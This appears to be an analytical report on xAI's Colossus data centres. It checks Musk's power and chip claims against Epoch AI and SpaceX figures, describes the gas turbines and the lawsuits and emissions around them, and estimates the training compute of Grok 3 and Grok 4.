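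Reading the one-gigawatt figure as the planned size fits the first part of Musk's post better than the second, since a site that "upgrades" to 1.5 gigawatts in April should already have one gigawatt in January. On April 6, Epoch AI estimated that the site had 490 megawatts, about a third of what Musk had forecast for that month.

Musk's claim to be first was also doubtful. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), published in November, Epoch AI projected that Amazon's New Carlisle site would pass a gigawatt of total site power in January, a month before Colossus 2. In December, Lee (2025) ranked Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site first by computing capacity in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*.

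In November, when xAI was projecting a twelve-month build, Epoch AI forecast that Colossus 2 would pass a gigawatt of total power in February. That was too early, and the revised date of May was much closer. Assuming the usual factor of 1.4 for cooling and losses, total power was still below 0.7 gigawatts on April 6 and above 1.3 gigawatts by June 15.

xAI does not appear to have answered the criticism at the time. ITC.ua reports that Grok, when asked, agreed that the launch might be happening in phases. The chatbot's answer also drew on media reports, so it isn't evidence of what xAI had installed.

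Epoch AI estimates that the site had 278,000 H100-equivalents in January, slightly too few for a three-month training run of 10^27 FLOP. By April 6 it had enough, if all its chips could work on one run.

### Claimed and observed capacity

The table compares Musk's statements and SpaceX's reported capacity with Epoch AI's estimates of IT power. The last column adds Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2.

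| Date | Musk on Colossus 2 | SpaceX, both sites | Epoch AI, Colossus 2 | Epoch AI, both sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | – | 0.4 GW | 0 | 0.28 GW |
| September–October 2025 | – | 0.6 GW | 0.24 GW | 0.51 GW |
| January 2026 | 1 GW | 0.7 GW | 0.24 GW | 0.58 GW |
| April 2026 | 1.5 GW (forecast) | 1.0 GW | 0.49 GW | 0.83 GW |
| June 2026 | – | 1.4 GW | 0.95 GW | 1.29 GW |
| Autumn 2026 | – | 1.7 GW | 1.25 GW | 1.59 GW |
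| Early 2027 (forecasts) | about 2.5 GW | around 3 GW | 1.53 GW | 1.87 GW |

SpaceX's reported figures are much closer to Epoch AI's estimates than the figures in Musk's posts are. In June 2026 the two differed by only 8%, with SpaceX reporting 1.4 gigawatts of nameplate capacity and Epoch AI estimating about 1.29 gigawatts of IT power.

The two totals are that close partly because they are defined differently. Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment to the power figures in SpaceX's filing, while SpaceX's nameplate capacity appears to leave that equipment out. Without the 14%, Epoch AI's total for June falls to 1.13 gigawatts, about 0.27 below SpaceX's. The gap would be about 0.27 gigawatts in April and 0.19 in January.

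A block of 110,000 GB300s draws 0.22 gigawatts, so SpaceX's count was about one block higher than Epoch AI's each time. SpaceX's count can include installed chips that are still waiting for cooling, power or testing. Epoch AI may also have counted too few chips, because it describes its June estimate as a minimum and included only the clusters listed in the registration statement, which SpaceX had written before the end of June.

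The agreement is only partly independent, because Epoch AI took its chip counts and power figures for Colossus 2 from SpaceX. The images add evidence that the site had roughly enough cooling and generating equipment for those chips, but not enough in January for the gigawatt Musk claimed. The images and SemiAnalysis's early count of the chillers are good grounds for trusting the filing's account of Colossus 2 to within about one block of chips.

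### Later updates

Epoch AI was slow to record the next expansion. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on November 6, still listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, second to New Carlisle at 1,037, although Musk had reported 550,000 chips at Colossus 2 six weeks earlier. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate to 1,246 megawatts, which makes Colossus 2 the largest AI data centre it knows of. At SpaceX's power per chip, plus the usual 14%, 550,000 chips would draw 1,243 megawatts, so the new estimate probably uses Musk's count.

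On December 6, Musk replied to a post on X that quoted the 1,246 megawatts. According to Tesla Mag's *Colossus 2 doublera « d'ici 30 jours »* (2026) ("Colossus 2 will double 'within 30 days'"), he didn't dispute the number and wrote that the site would have about double that capacity in about 30 days. The 1,246 megawatts was still less than the 1.5 gigawatts he had forecast for April.

Doubling would bring Colossus 2 to about 2.5 gigawatts in early January 2027. By Epoch AI's method, that would take about 550,000 more chips, most of the 660,000 that Musk announced in September. In August, Epoch AI projected only 1.53 gigawatts by late February.

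That projection already looks too cautious. It was based on xAI finishing the third building in February 2027. The building is probably Minihard, which Musk announced in July as a home for 220,000 GB300s (Heffernan, 2026, *SpaceX*). Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel (2026) report in *Elon Is Doing It Again* that xAI had finished building it by early November, after about five months. They estimate that Colossus 2 is adding nearly two gigawatts in just under a year.

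A finished building still needs chips, power and cooling before it adds any training capacity. To double the site, xAI would need to add about as much cooling as it had installed there in all of 2025 and 2026, so images from January should show whether Musk's latest forecast was right.

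## How the sites are powered, from permits, utility records and lawsuits

Doubling Colossus 2 by January would take a lot of electricity as well as cooling. xAI powers the site with its own gas turbines. Turbines pollute the air, so an operator normally needs a permit before installing them. xAI's permits, its correspondence with regulators and the lawsuits over its turbines show how much generating capacity each site had and when. That capacity limits how many chips xAI could have been running.

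### Why xAI brought its own turbines

xAI installed chips faster than the Memphis utility could connect them to the grid. Colossus 1 had 200,000 chips by February 2025, but Epoch AI found that workers had not quite finished connecting the site's second substation on March 6. A third substation was still under construction in October, more than a year after the first chips went into service.

xAI filled the gap with gas turbines, which work like jet engines except that the spinning shaft drives a generator. Its turbines arrive on trailers, and most produce 13 to 25 megawatts each. A developer can rent such units and start them within weeks, whereas the wait for some large turbines now exceeds five years, according to an Oak Ridge report cited in The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026).

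At Colossus 2, xAI set up the power plant before it had finished the first cluster. Its subsidiary MZX Tech bought land for the plant in July 2025, and the first three turbines were there on August 1. These dates come from the *Complaint* (2026) that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, filed to open its lawsuit over the turbines. The attached emails between xAI's consultants and state regulators are the best record of the early months.

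### How turbines, batteries and substations work together

A substation takes power from high-voltage transmission lines and lowers the voltage so a building can use it. On-site turbines feed the same building through their own transformers. xAI also connects large batteries to the supply, mainly Tesla Megapacks, each about the size of a shipping container.

The batteries are there because training makes the power draw swing. In each step, the chips draw close to full power while they calculate and much less while they wait for one another's corrections. In an ordinary data centre, the peaks and dips of thousands of unrelated jobs largely cancel out, but in a training run all the chips' power draw rises and falls together. The draw also drops suddenly when a fault stops the run.

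If the first cluster at Colossus 2, rated at 210 megawatts, fell to half power for one second at the end of each training step, the power plant would have to cut its output by 105 megawatts and raise it again every few seconds. That change is more than the output of four of its larger turbines. A turbine can't change its output that fast. When the load falls, the shaft speeds up and the frequency of the current rises with it. If the frequency moves too far, safety equipment disconnects the turbine.

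A battery can switch between charging and discharging in a fraction of a second, so it absorbs the surplus while the chips wait and returns it when they resume. The turbines then see a nearly constant load. This takes very little energy, since 105 megawatts for one second is 29 kilowatt-hours, about what an American household uses in a day. For smoothing, xAI therefore needs high power output from its batteries more than it needs storage capacity. Capacity becomes important when a turbine fails and the batteries have to replace its output until another one starts.

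### Colossus 1: from 35 turbines to 15

xAI had 16 turbines at Colossus 1 in August 2024, with a capacity of about 105 megawatts, according to the NAACP. By March 31, 2025 it had 35, with 421 megawatts. The NAACP is xAI's opponent in court, but there is other evidence for a number in this range. Thermal images from April 2025 showed more than 30 turbines in use, as reported in Floodlight's *Thermal Drone Footage Shows Musk’s AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations*.

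Musk announced that 100,000 chips were online on September 2. Epoch AI estimates their IT power at 139 megawatts, or about 195 with its usual allowance for cooling and losses. The 16 turbines counted in August could supply just over half of that. Unless xAI added more turbines in the last days of August, it needed about 90 megawatts from the grid to run every chip at full power. By the following March, the 35 turbines could have powered the whole site without the grid.

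xAI ran these turbines without an air permit at first, relying on a local exemption for equipment that stays no longer than 364 days, according to The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company*. In July 2025 the Shelby County Health Department, which regulates air pollution in Memphis, gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines. xAI removed the other 20, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reports.

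The county's permit sets strict limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog and fine particles. All 15 turbines must have selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which mixes ammonia into the exhaust and passes it over a catalyst to turn most of the NOx into nitrogen and water. The exhaust may contain at most two parts per million of NOx, and the turbines together may emit at most 87 tons a year.

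The Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit law firm, challenged the permit on behalf of the NAACP and the Memphis group Young, Gifted & Green. On December 15, 2025, the county's air pollution board voted six to one to dismiss the appeal as moot, meaning it saw no dispute left to settle. The vote appears in *Primary documents*, an unsigned compilation of records about the project.

The 15 remaining turbines are together rated at about 250 megawatts, judging by Mississippi's records for the same model, but they probably deliver closer to 195. Cleanview put the site's total power at about 500 megawatts in May 2026, which implies that the grid supplied 250 to 300 megawatts, up to twice the 150 that the utility expected in 2024. xAI paid for part of the grid expansion, including $35 million for a substation.

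Colossus 1 needs about 475 megawatts, including cooling and losses, to run all its chips at full power. The grid would cover only about 60% of that, so the site still depends on its permitted turbines.

### Colossus 2: a power plant across the state line

The turbines for Colossus 2 stand on the site of a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile from the data centre in Memphis. There were three in August 2025, 18 by the end of October and 27 by mid-December. The number then more than doubled in a few months, mostly out of public view. *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* reports that Reuters obtained emails in July 2026 listing 59 turbines, two of them at an unknown second location, while xAI had publicly acknowledged only 27.

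By the end of that month Southaven had 69 turbines, according to the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order*, a settlement between the state and MZX Tech. An appendix to the order lists each turbine's rated capacity, and *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) gives their sum as 1,771 megawatts. Only 14 of the turbines had SCR.

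All 69 are temporary. xAI is building a permanent plant on the same land, which the state's permit board unanimously approved on March 10, 2026. The permit covers 41 turbines totaling about 1,200 megawatts, all with SCR, and limits their NOx emissions to 423 tons a year. The state held one public hearing, three weeks before the vote. In emails quoted by the NAACP, federal and state officials wrote of a "rush to get this permit finalized". Opponents challenged the decision, but the board upheld it after a two-day hearing in November, according to *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026).

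xAI told the court that the permanent plant would be ready in early 2027, according to Our Tupelo's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit*. Under the agreed order, it was to start retiring temporary turbines on August 18, 2026, although some may stay up to five months past their original deadline, as Rozier (2026) reports in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*. SpaceX has promised to remove the last of them by July 2027.

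Crossing the state line gave xAI a different regulator. In July 2025, the same month that Shelby County required SCR on every turbine at Colossus 1, xAI emailed the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality about its plans for Southaven. Four days later, the department confirmed that temporary turbines there needed no permit. Epoch AI suggests that xAI chose Mississippi "possibly to secure faster approval". There is no public record of xAI's reasons, and a former power plant would have been attractive anyway if its gas and grid connections were still usable.

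### The legal dispute

The lawsuit depends on whether a turbine on a trailer is a mobile or a stationary source of pollution. Under the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution, a company needs a permit before building a large stationary source and must fit it with the best available pollution controls. Mobile sources, such as trucks, trains and construction machines, do not need these permits but have their own emission standards.

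The Mississippi regulators treated the turbines as mobile provided that each stayed on its trailer and left within twelve months. xAI used the same argument in court. In April, Green Building Law Update's *Why xAI Is Likely to Prevail in NAACP Data Center Lawsuit* (2026) supported it, arguing that regulators have long exempted sources that operate for less than a year from the permit system, and that the turbines only supply power until a grid connection is ready.

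The second part of that argument fits the facts poorly. xAI is replacing the temporary turbines with a permanent gas plant, and although most units may stay only about a year, the fleet will have operated in Southaven for nearly two years. Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which leases out the turbines, has a contract to power Colossus 2 for an initial seven years. Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe these arrangements in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*.

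The NAACP answers the first part by citing the wording of the rules. Under the federal standards, a turbine is stationary if it does not propel itself while operating, even if it sits on a vehicle. Mississippi's rules list fifteen exemptions from permits, none of them for temporary use. The NAACP also points to the concrete pads xAI laid under the turbines. Each turbine weighs 200,000 pounds and is more than 100 feet long, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026).

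In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finalised new standards for gas turbines and rejected the idea that portable ones are exempt, warning that an exemption "could leave these engines subject to no emission standards at all". The standards are more lenient for temporary turbines, as a new unit that stays up to 24 months can meet its NOx limit without SCR. In July, however, the agency's head, Lee Zeldin, backed the Justice Department's attempt to end the NAACP's lawsuit, according to *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026).

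The Justice Department had asked to join the case in June. It argued that only the federal government may decide whether to pursue such claims, and that stopping the turbines would harm national security because the military uses a version of Grok. Judge Debra Brown let the department join but refused on October 19 to dismiss the case. She did not consider the national security concerns relevant, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*.

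On October 30 Brown also rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. She ruled that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules, that the NAACP may sue, and that the Clean Air Act's provision allowing citizens to sue is constitutional. The ruling removes xAI's main defence but does not find the company liable, and xAI can still appeal.

State regulators have not changed their position. A spokesperson for the Mississippi department said that the agency is not a party to the case and that the ruling does not bind it, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. The turbines were therefore still running with the state's consent in early December 2026. The NAACP had asked the court on May 6 to shut them down while the case continues, but Brown had not decided that request as of the October ruling.

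xAI has much more to fear from a shutdown than from a fine. The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million a year. Anthropic's rent of $1.25 billion a month brings in nearly that much every day.

The state has been stricter about water. It found in July 2026 that MZX Tech had begun building on about 30 acres in Southaven without the permits required to protect streams from construction runoff. SpaceX told investors in October that the fines could reach $6.1 million.

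### Emissions and air quality

The NAACP estimated in April that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of NOx a year, along with 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. By October, it estimated that the larger fleet could emit more than 5,000 tons of NOx a year. These estimates assume the turbines run all year. Hourly emissions are not reported for the fleet, so two research groups used satellites to find out how much it actually emits.

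Gauld and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the non-profit Carbon Mapper, used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that maps nitrogen dioxide over the United States every daylight hour. They rotated each image so that the wind always blew in the same direction, averaged the images over two-week periods, and subtracted the pattern from before the turbines arrived. To check the method, they applied it to seven power plants with monitors in their chimneys. Its results were too low by a factor of 1.78, so they scaled up their estimate for Southaven accordingly.

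A plume was first detected in December 2025. After February 2026, emissions averaged 870 ± 165 kilograms of NOx an hour. That is about 19 times the 47 kilograms an hour that the permanent plant's permit allows.

Qiang and colleagues, based in Hong Kong, used the same instrument to test whether the change in nitrogen dioxide was unusual. They compared levels within 5 kilometres of the turbines with those 10 to 20 kilometres away, at the same hours and on the same days in 2024, 2025 and 2026. From April to July 2026, the local excess grew by an amount equal to 49% of the earlier average over the site. Measurements from a second satellite confirmed the increase, which was the most anomalous at any of 656 urban locations in any year since 2020. The excess grew as xAI added turbines without SCR, and it extended downwind.

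The two groups agree that the turbines caused the increase, but they disagree about how much NOx the turbines emitted. Qiang and colleagues calculated 216 kilograms an hour for April to July from the list of turbines, the emission rate of each model and the share of time the turbines ran. That is a quarter of the satellite estimate, but still between four and five times the level permitted for the permanent plant.

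The lower figure has better support. Pipeline gas deliveries to the plant from mid-July to September imply between 181 and 309 kilograms an hour, if the turbines perform like similar units tested elsewhere. The higher figure, 870 kilograms an hour, comes to about 8,400 tons a year, well above the NAACP's figure for what the fleet could emit. For the higher figure to be right, the turbines would have to be several times dirtier than the tested units. Measurements from the exhaust stacks in Southaven would settle the question, but neither group had them.

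About 116,000 people live in the area where Qiang and colleagues found a marked increase. Two-thirds live in Tennessee, and 76% are Black. Using the lower emission figure, the researchers estimate that fine particles formed from the NOx cause 4.4 early deaths a year, or about 8.5 if they assume a stronger link between particles and mortality. The estimate leaves out ozone, childhood asthma and the particles that the turbines emit directly.

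More than 80% of the estimated deaths occur outside Mississippi, because the particles form slowly and travel far. The turbines without selective catalytic reduction (SCR) produce 98% of the NOx, and adding SCR to them would prevent 88% of the deaths. On a new turbine, SCR takes nine or ten years to prevent enough harm to justify its cost. If Mississippi counted only the harm to its own residents, SCR would not justify its cost even over 30 years. Because Mississippi approves turbines for one year at a time, it has little reason to require SCR.

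SpaceX replies that its data "shows that local air quality continues to meet or exceed EPA standards" (Engadget, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year*, 2026). State regulators say the temporary turbines comply with state rules. When they approved the permanent plant, one official said no nearby residents would face unhealthy pollution levels, according to Particle News' *Mississippi Regulators Approve xAI’s 41-Turbine Gas Plant for Southaven Data Hubs*. Governor Tate Reeves has defended the project, citing the thousands of jobs it is expected to create.

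Public records aren't enough to confirm SpaceX's statement for nitrogen dioxide, because the nearest official monitors are 25 and 28 kilometres away, outside the affected area, and the closer one had reported no data for 2026 by the end of May. The NAACP says that ozone, which NOx helps to form, had exceeded the federal standard for several years at monitors in and around Memphis. The ozone problem therefore predates the Southaven turbines, but it makes a general claim of clean air hard to accept.

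### How power limits the number of chips

The turbine records can be used to estimate the maximum number of chips xAI could run at Colossus 2. The table shows the turbines' total capacity divided by 1.4, Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling and losses, alongside Epoch AI's estimates of IT power.

| Date | Turbine capacity | IT power it could support | Epoch AI's estimate of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
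| October 2025 | 0.40 GW | 0.29 GW | 0.24 GW |
| January 2026 | 0.50 GW | 0.35 GW | 0.24 GW |
| April 2026 | 1.0 GW | 0.7 GW | 0.49 GW |
| June 2026 | at least 1.5 GW | 1.1 GW | 0.95 GW |
| Autumn 2026 | at most 1.77 GW | 1.26 GW | 1.25 GW |

The capacities are rough because some sources use a turbine's rated output and others use the lower output xAI expected in Southaven. The table also leaves out any grid power at Colossus 2 because there is no reliable figure for it.

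Every estimate fits within the power available at the site, which further supports SpaceX's chip counts. The limited power also counts against Musk's January 2026 gigawatt claim, since a gigawatt of chips would have needed about 1.4 gigawatts of generation, nearly three times what the site had.

By autumn the turbines had almost no spare capacity. Some are always out of service for maintenance, and many deliver less than their rated output. To run all 550,000 chips at full power, xAI would need either grid power in addition to the turbines or unusually efficient cooling.

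Generating capacity is weak evidence of how hard the chips were working. On October 31, 2025, an aerial thermal image showed at least nine of the 18 turbines running. Nine such turbines produce about 160 megawatts, roughly half of what the first cluster needs at full load. The image shows only one moment, but emission figures also suggest partial use over a longer period. The fleet's average output from April to July 2026 was about 590 megawatts, or some 40% of its capacity, as calculated from the total NOx and the NOx per megawatt-hour in the study by Qiang and colleagues.

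That would support about 0.42 gigawatts of IT power, less than Epoch AI's estimate for any date in those months. Many chips may still have been in testing or idle, they may have drawn less than their rated power even when running, or the grid may have supplied the rest. In any case, multiplying the number of installed chips by the calendar time would overstate the training compute that xAI got from Colossus 2 in that period.

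The power supply also casts doubt on Musk's forecast of about 2.5 gigawatts at Colossus 2 in early January 2027. If the figure refers to IT power, running that many chips would take at least 3 gigawatts of generation, even with very efficient cooling. The agreed order bars new temporary turbines, and the authorisation for all 14 units with SCR expires at the end of December. Even if xAI finished the whole permanent plant in time, that plant and the remaining temporary turbines would total about 2.7 gigawatts. Musk could still be right about installed chips if some of them do not yet have power.

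A larger power shortfall begins in July 2027, when the last temporary turbines are due to be removed. The permanent plant's 1.2 gigawatts would support about 0.86 gigawatts of IT power, roughly two-thirds of what Colossus 2 already has. To keep all its present chips running, xAI will need a large grid connection, another power plant or an extension from the state. It will need still more power for the chips it plans to add.

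Even so, the permanent plant alone could power about 375,000 GB300s, equivalent to more than 900,000 H100s, or three times what a three-month training run of 10^27 FLOP requires. The greater risk to such a run is a court order that stops the temporary turbines before the permanent plant is ready, because Colossus 2 would then lose nearly all its known power supply.

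## xAI's claims about Grok 3 and Grok 4 training compute, and outside estimates

xAI trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 at Colossus 1, before the first cluster at Colossus 2 was ready. Its launch announcements give no FLOP total for either model. At each launch the company described the training compute as a multiple of some earlier amount, usually ten times, so outsiders have had to work out the totals from chip counts, dates and prices. The most plausible totals are 3 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3 and 4 to 6 × 10^26 for Grok 4.

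### Ten times Grok 2

Musk and xAI have given different versions of the claim that Grok 3 used ten times as much compute. Before the launch, Musk said that pretraining had taken ten times as much compute as Grok 2's, on 100,000 H100s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. During the launch livestream on February 17, 2025, xAI's researchers said 10 to 15 times, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025). xAI's written announcement, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), doesn't mention Grok 2 and claims "10x the compute of previous state-of-the-art models".

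All three versions imply similar totals. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 2 took 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and 10 to 15 times that is 3.0 to 4.5 × 10^26. It estimates 3.8 × 10^25 each for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, two leading 2024 models from other developers, and ten times that is 3.8 × 10^26. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3 itself is 4.6 × 10^26, about 15 times its estimate for Grok 2 and so at the top of the range xAI gave.

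The number of chips used to train Grok 2 is also uncertain. Hetzner reported that xAI used about 15,000 H100s. But in Business Today's *The Birth of Grok-3*, a dramatised account of the livestream, an engineer recalls that xAI could barely get 8,000 chips running at a time, and Musk puts the effective number at 6,500. At 40% MFU, 15,000 H100s would take 59 days to perform the 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates, and 8,000 would take 110 days. Developers have trained models for both lengths of time, so either chip count is compatible with the estimate.

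Buntz (2025), in *Musk's xAI launches Grok 3*, wrote that the model had reportedly used around 200 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). Llama 3.1 took about 31 million. Buntz doesn't attribute the Grok 3 figure to xAI, but it fits the known dates. Colossus 1 opened with 100,000 chips at the start of September 2024, and xAI finished pretraining early in January, according to Junge in *Some Grok 3 Launch Highlights*. Running continuously, 100,000 chips would reach 200 million GPU-hours in about 83 days, which is less than the roughly four months between those dates.

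### The first model above 10^26 FLOP

The number of GPU-hours limits how small Grok 3's training compute could have been. An H100 running at its full 16-bit speed performs 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP per hour, so 200 million hours at full speed would come to 7.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The table shows the totals at more realistic speeds.

| Share of 16-bit peak speed | Training compute from 200 million H100-hours |
|---|---|
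| 14% | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 30% | 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 40% | 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 50% | 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 65% | 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP |

Grok 3 would have stayed below 10^26 FLOP only if xAI had used less than 14% of the chips' peak speed. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the institute calculates such figures, gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. A leaked memo later put xAI's utilisation at 11%, and at that rate Grok 3 would have used about 8 × 10^25 FLOP. If its pretraining ran at anywhere near typical utilisation, though, Grok 3 easily passed the threshold. Even Epoch AI's most reliable grade of estimate allows for a threefold error, and a third of 4.6 × 10^26 is still 1.5 × 10^26.

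It is harder to be sure that Grok 3 was the first, because Epoch AI can only rank models whose training compute it can estimate. It has no estimate for OpenAI's o1 or Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which both came out shortly before Grok 3, and its figure for GPT-4o is a rough estimate based on test scores. It lists GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released ten days after Grok 3, at only 6.4 × 10^25. The claim therefore applies only to models with compute estimates, and Grok 3 has one partly because xAI was open about its chips.

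To reach Epoch AI's figure of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 200 million chip-hours, xAI would have needed 65% of the 16-bit peak, well above the typical range. xAI may have trained in 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes twice as fast, so the same total would need only 32% of the 8-bit peak. Or it may have used more chip time than Buntz reported. If all 100,000 chips had worked from the beginning of September to early January, they would have reached 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP at 44% of the 16-bit peak.

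xAI has not said which format it used, but its own multiple is weak evidence against efficient 8-bit training. At 40% of the 8-bit peak, 200 million hours would give 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, or 19 times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 2. xAI claimed 15 at most, and a company announcing a new model has no obvious reason to understate the increase.

### What xAI said about Grok 4

xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9, 2025. A slide at the start of the presentation compared the compute of successive models. It gave Grok 4 the same amount of pretraining as Grok 3 and about as much again in reinforcement learning (RL). TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier* (2025) reported the next day that this equal split was a first in the industry. Until then, RL had usually been a small addition to pretraining.

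xAI's written announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), is consistent with the slide. The company says it used its 200,000-GPU cluster to run RL "at pretraining scale". It also says it expanded its collection of tasks with checkable answers from mainly mathematics and coding to many other fields, so that the model would have enough to practise on.

xAI gave no unit in either the slide or the announcement, so "compute" could mean FLOP or how long the chips were busy. xAI also left out the number format and the utilisation, which outsiders would need to convert between the two.

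Musk said at the launch that xAI had increased training tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again to Grok 4. R&D World quotes him as saying this made "100 times more training than Grok 2". According to a machine transcript of the podcast episode *Elon Musk’s Gives AI Updates!!!* (Elon Musk Thinking, 2025), a colleague immediately qualified this by explaining that the first increase was in pretraining and the second was in reasoning and RL.

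The second tenfold increase therefore starts from a much smaller amount of compute than the first. The Information's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports the narrower claim that xAI used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. The table combines this claim with the slide, taking Grok 2's pretraining compute as one unit.

| Model | Pretraining | RL | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
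| Grok 2 | 1 | little | about 1 |
| Grok 3 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Grok 4 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

By this count, Grok 4 took about 20 times as much compute as Grok 2 and less than twice as much as Grok 3. Musk got his factor of 100 by multiplying an increase in one stage of training by an increase in another. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* makes a similar mistake when it reports that all of Grok 4's training took over ten times as much processing power as its predecessor's.

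Colossus 1 could hardly have delivered 100 times Grok 2's compute, or 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The site could have supplied about 790 million GPU-hours between early January 2025, when Grok 3's pretraining ended, and the launch of Grok 4. This assumes 100,000 chips until February 17 and 200,000 after that, based on Epoch AI's dates and chip counts. If every chip had spent the whole time on Grok 4 at 40% of peak speed, the result would have been 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP. Adding Grok 3's pretraining brings the total to 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, about half of what Musk's figure requires.

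Jimmy Ba, one of xAI's founders, also said at the launch that Grok 4 used ten times more RL compute than any rival model. Outsiders couldn't check this because neither xAI nor its rivals published their RL compute.

### Why the unit matters

If "equal" on the slide means equal GPU-hours, Grok 4's RL stage used far fewer FLOP than pretraining, because chips do less arithmetic per hour in RL.

In pretraining, the model processes many thousands of tokens at once, since the whole text already exists. In RL, it has to write its own attempts one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip must fetch the model's active parameters from memory, but it performs only about two operations with each. An H100 can perform roughly 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, and a 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes, so a chip working on a single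 attempt would be idle more than 99% of the time.

Developers reduce the problem by generating hundreds of attempts side by side, so the chip can fetch each parameter once and use it many times. But every attempt needs its own working memory, which grows with the length of the text. Attempts at hard problems can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and an H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory in total. A mixture-of-experts model also spreads the attempts over different sub-networks, so fewer of them share each parameter. Some attempts take much longer than others, and chips that finish early may have to wait.

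API prices give a rough idea of how much more chip time per token it takes to generate RL attempts than to pretrain. xAI charged other companies $3 per million tokens that Grok 4 read and $15 per million that it wrote. Reading uses the chips in much the same way as pretraining, and writing uses them in the same way as generating RL attempts. If the prices reflect chip time, writing a token takes about five times as long as reading one. Prices also include a profit margin, which may differ between the two.

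### A lower estimate for Grok 4

By this estimate, Grok 4 used about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in total. Pretraining on 100,000 H100s for three months at 40% of their 16-bit peak accounts for 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If the slide means that RL used as many GPU-hours as pretraining, but at a third to a quarter of the efficiency, RL adds only about 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

The efficiency of RL is the weakest part of this estimate. In RL, the model writes attempts and then learns from them. Learning is about as efficient as pretraining, while writing is a fifth as efficient if the factor of five from the prices is right. If RL consisted only of writing, it would add just 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Learning from a token takes about three times as many FLOP as writing it. Suppose that writing runs at 8% of peak speed and learning at 40%. If the model learned from every token it wrote, the average for the whole stage would be 20%,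 half the rate of pretraining, and RL would add 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. In practice developers discard some attempts, for example when a problem is so easy that every attempt succeeds, and this would lower the average.

The total depends just as much on the pretraining estimate. The next table shows four possible totals, assuming RL is between a quarter and a third as efficient as pretraining.

| Meaning of "equal compute" | If pretraining took 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP | If pretraining took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
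|---|---|---|
| Equal GPU-hours | about 4 × 10^26 | about 6 × 10^26 |
| Equal FLOP | about 6 × 10^26 | about 9 × 10^26 |

Even the highest of these totals is below 10^27 FLOP. Grok 4 could have reached that level only if the slide understated the RL stage or both outside estimates of pretraining are too low. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* mentions suggestions that xAI had completed a 10^27 FLOP run and calls them dubious.

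The other standard method, which multiplies active parameters by training tokens, doesn't help with Grok 4 because xAI has disclosed neither number. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* lists the model at 1.7 trillion parameters, but that is the total, not the active count.

### Testing the two readings

GPU-hours are the more likely measure, given the number of chips xAI had. If pretraining took 200 million GPU-hours, an RL stage that used the same number would have taken 200,000 chips 42 days, or about a quarter of the 790 million GPU-hours available between January and July.

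An RL stage with the same number of FLOP would have taken much longer. At a third to a quarter of pretraining's efficiency, it would have needed 600 to 800 million GPU-hours, most or all of what the cluster could supply. At half the efficiency, the most favourable case above, it would have needed 400 million. xAI also had to finish Grok 3's own RL, run experiments and answer users' questions in that period. Musk said at the launch that the company was already training the next version of its underlying model and would finish within weeks.

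RL could still have used as many FLOP as pretraining if xAI made it unusually efficient. The company says new infrastructure and algorithms increased the "compute efficiency" of Grok 4's training sixfold. If this means the chips did six times as much arithmetic per hour, RL could have been as efficient as pretraining. It could also mean the model learned more from each FLOP, which would leave the FLOP total unchanged. The gain was probably a mixture of the two, because better infrastructure would increase the arithmetic done per hour and a better training algorithm would increase what the model learned from each FLOP.

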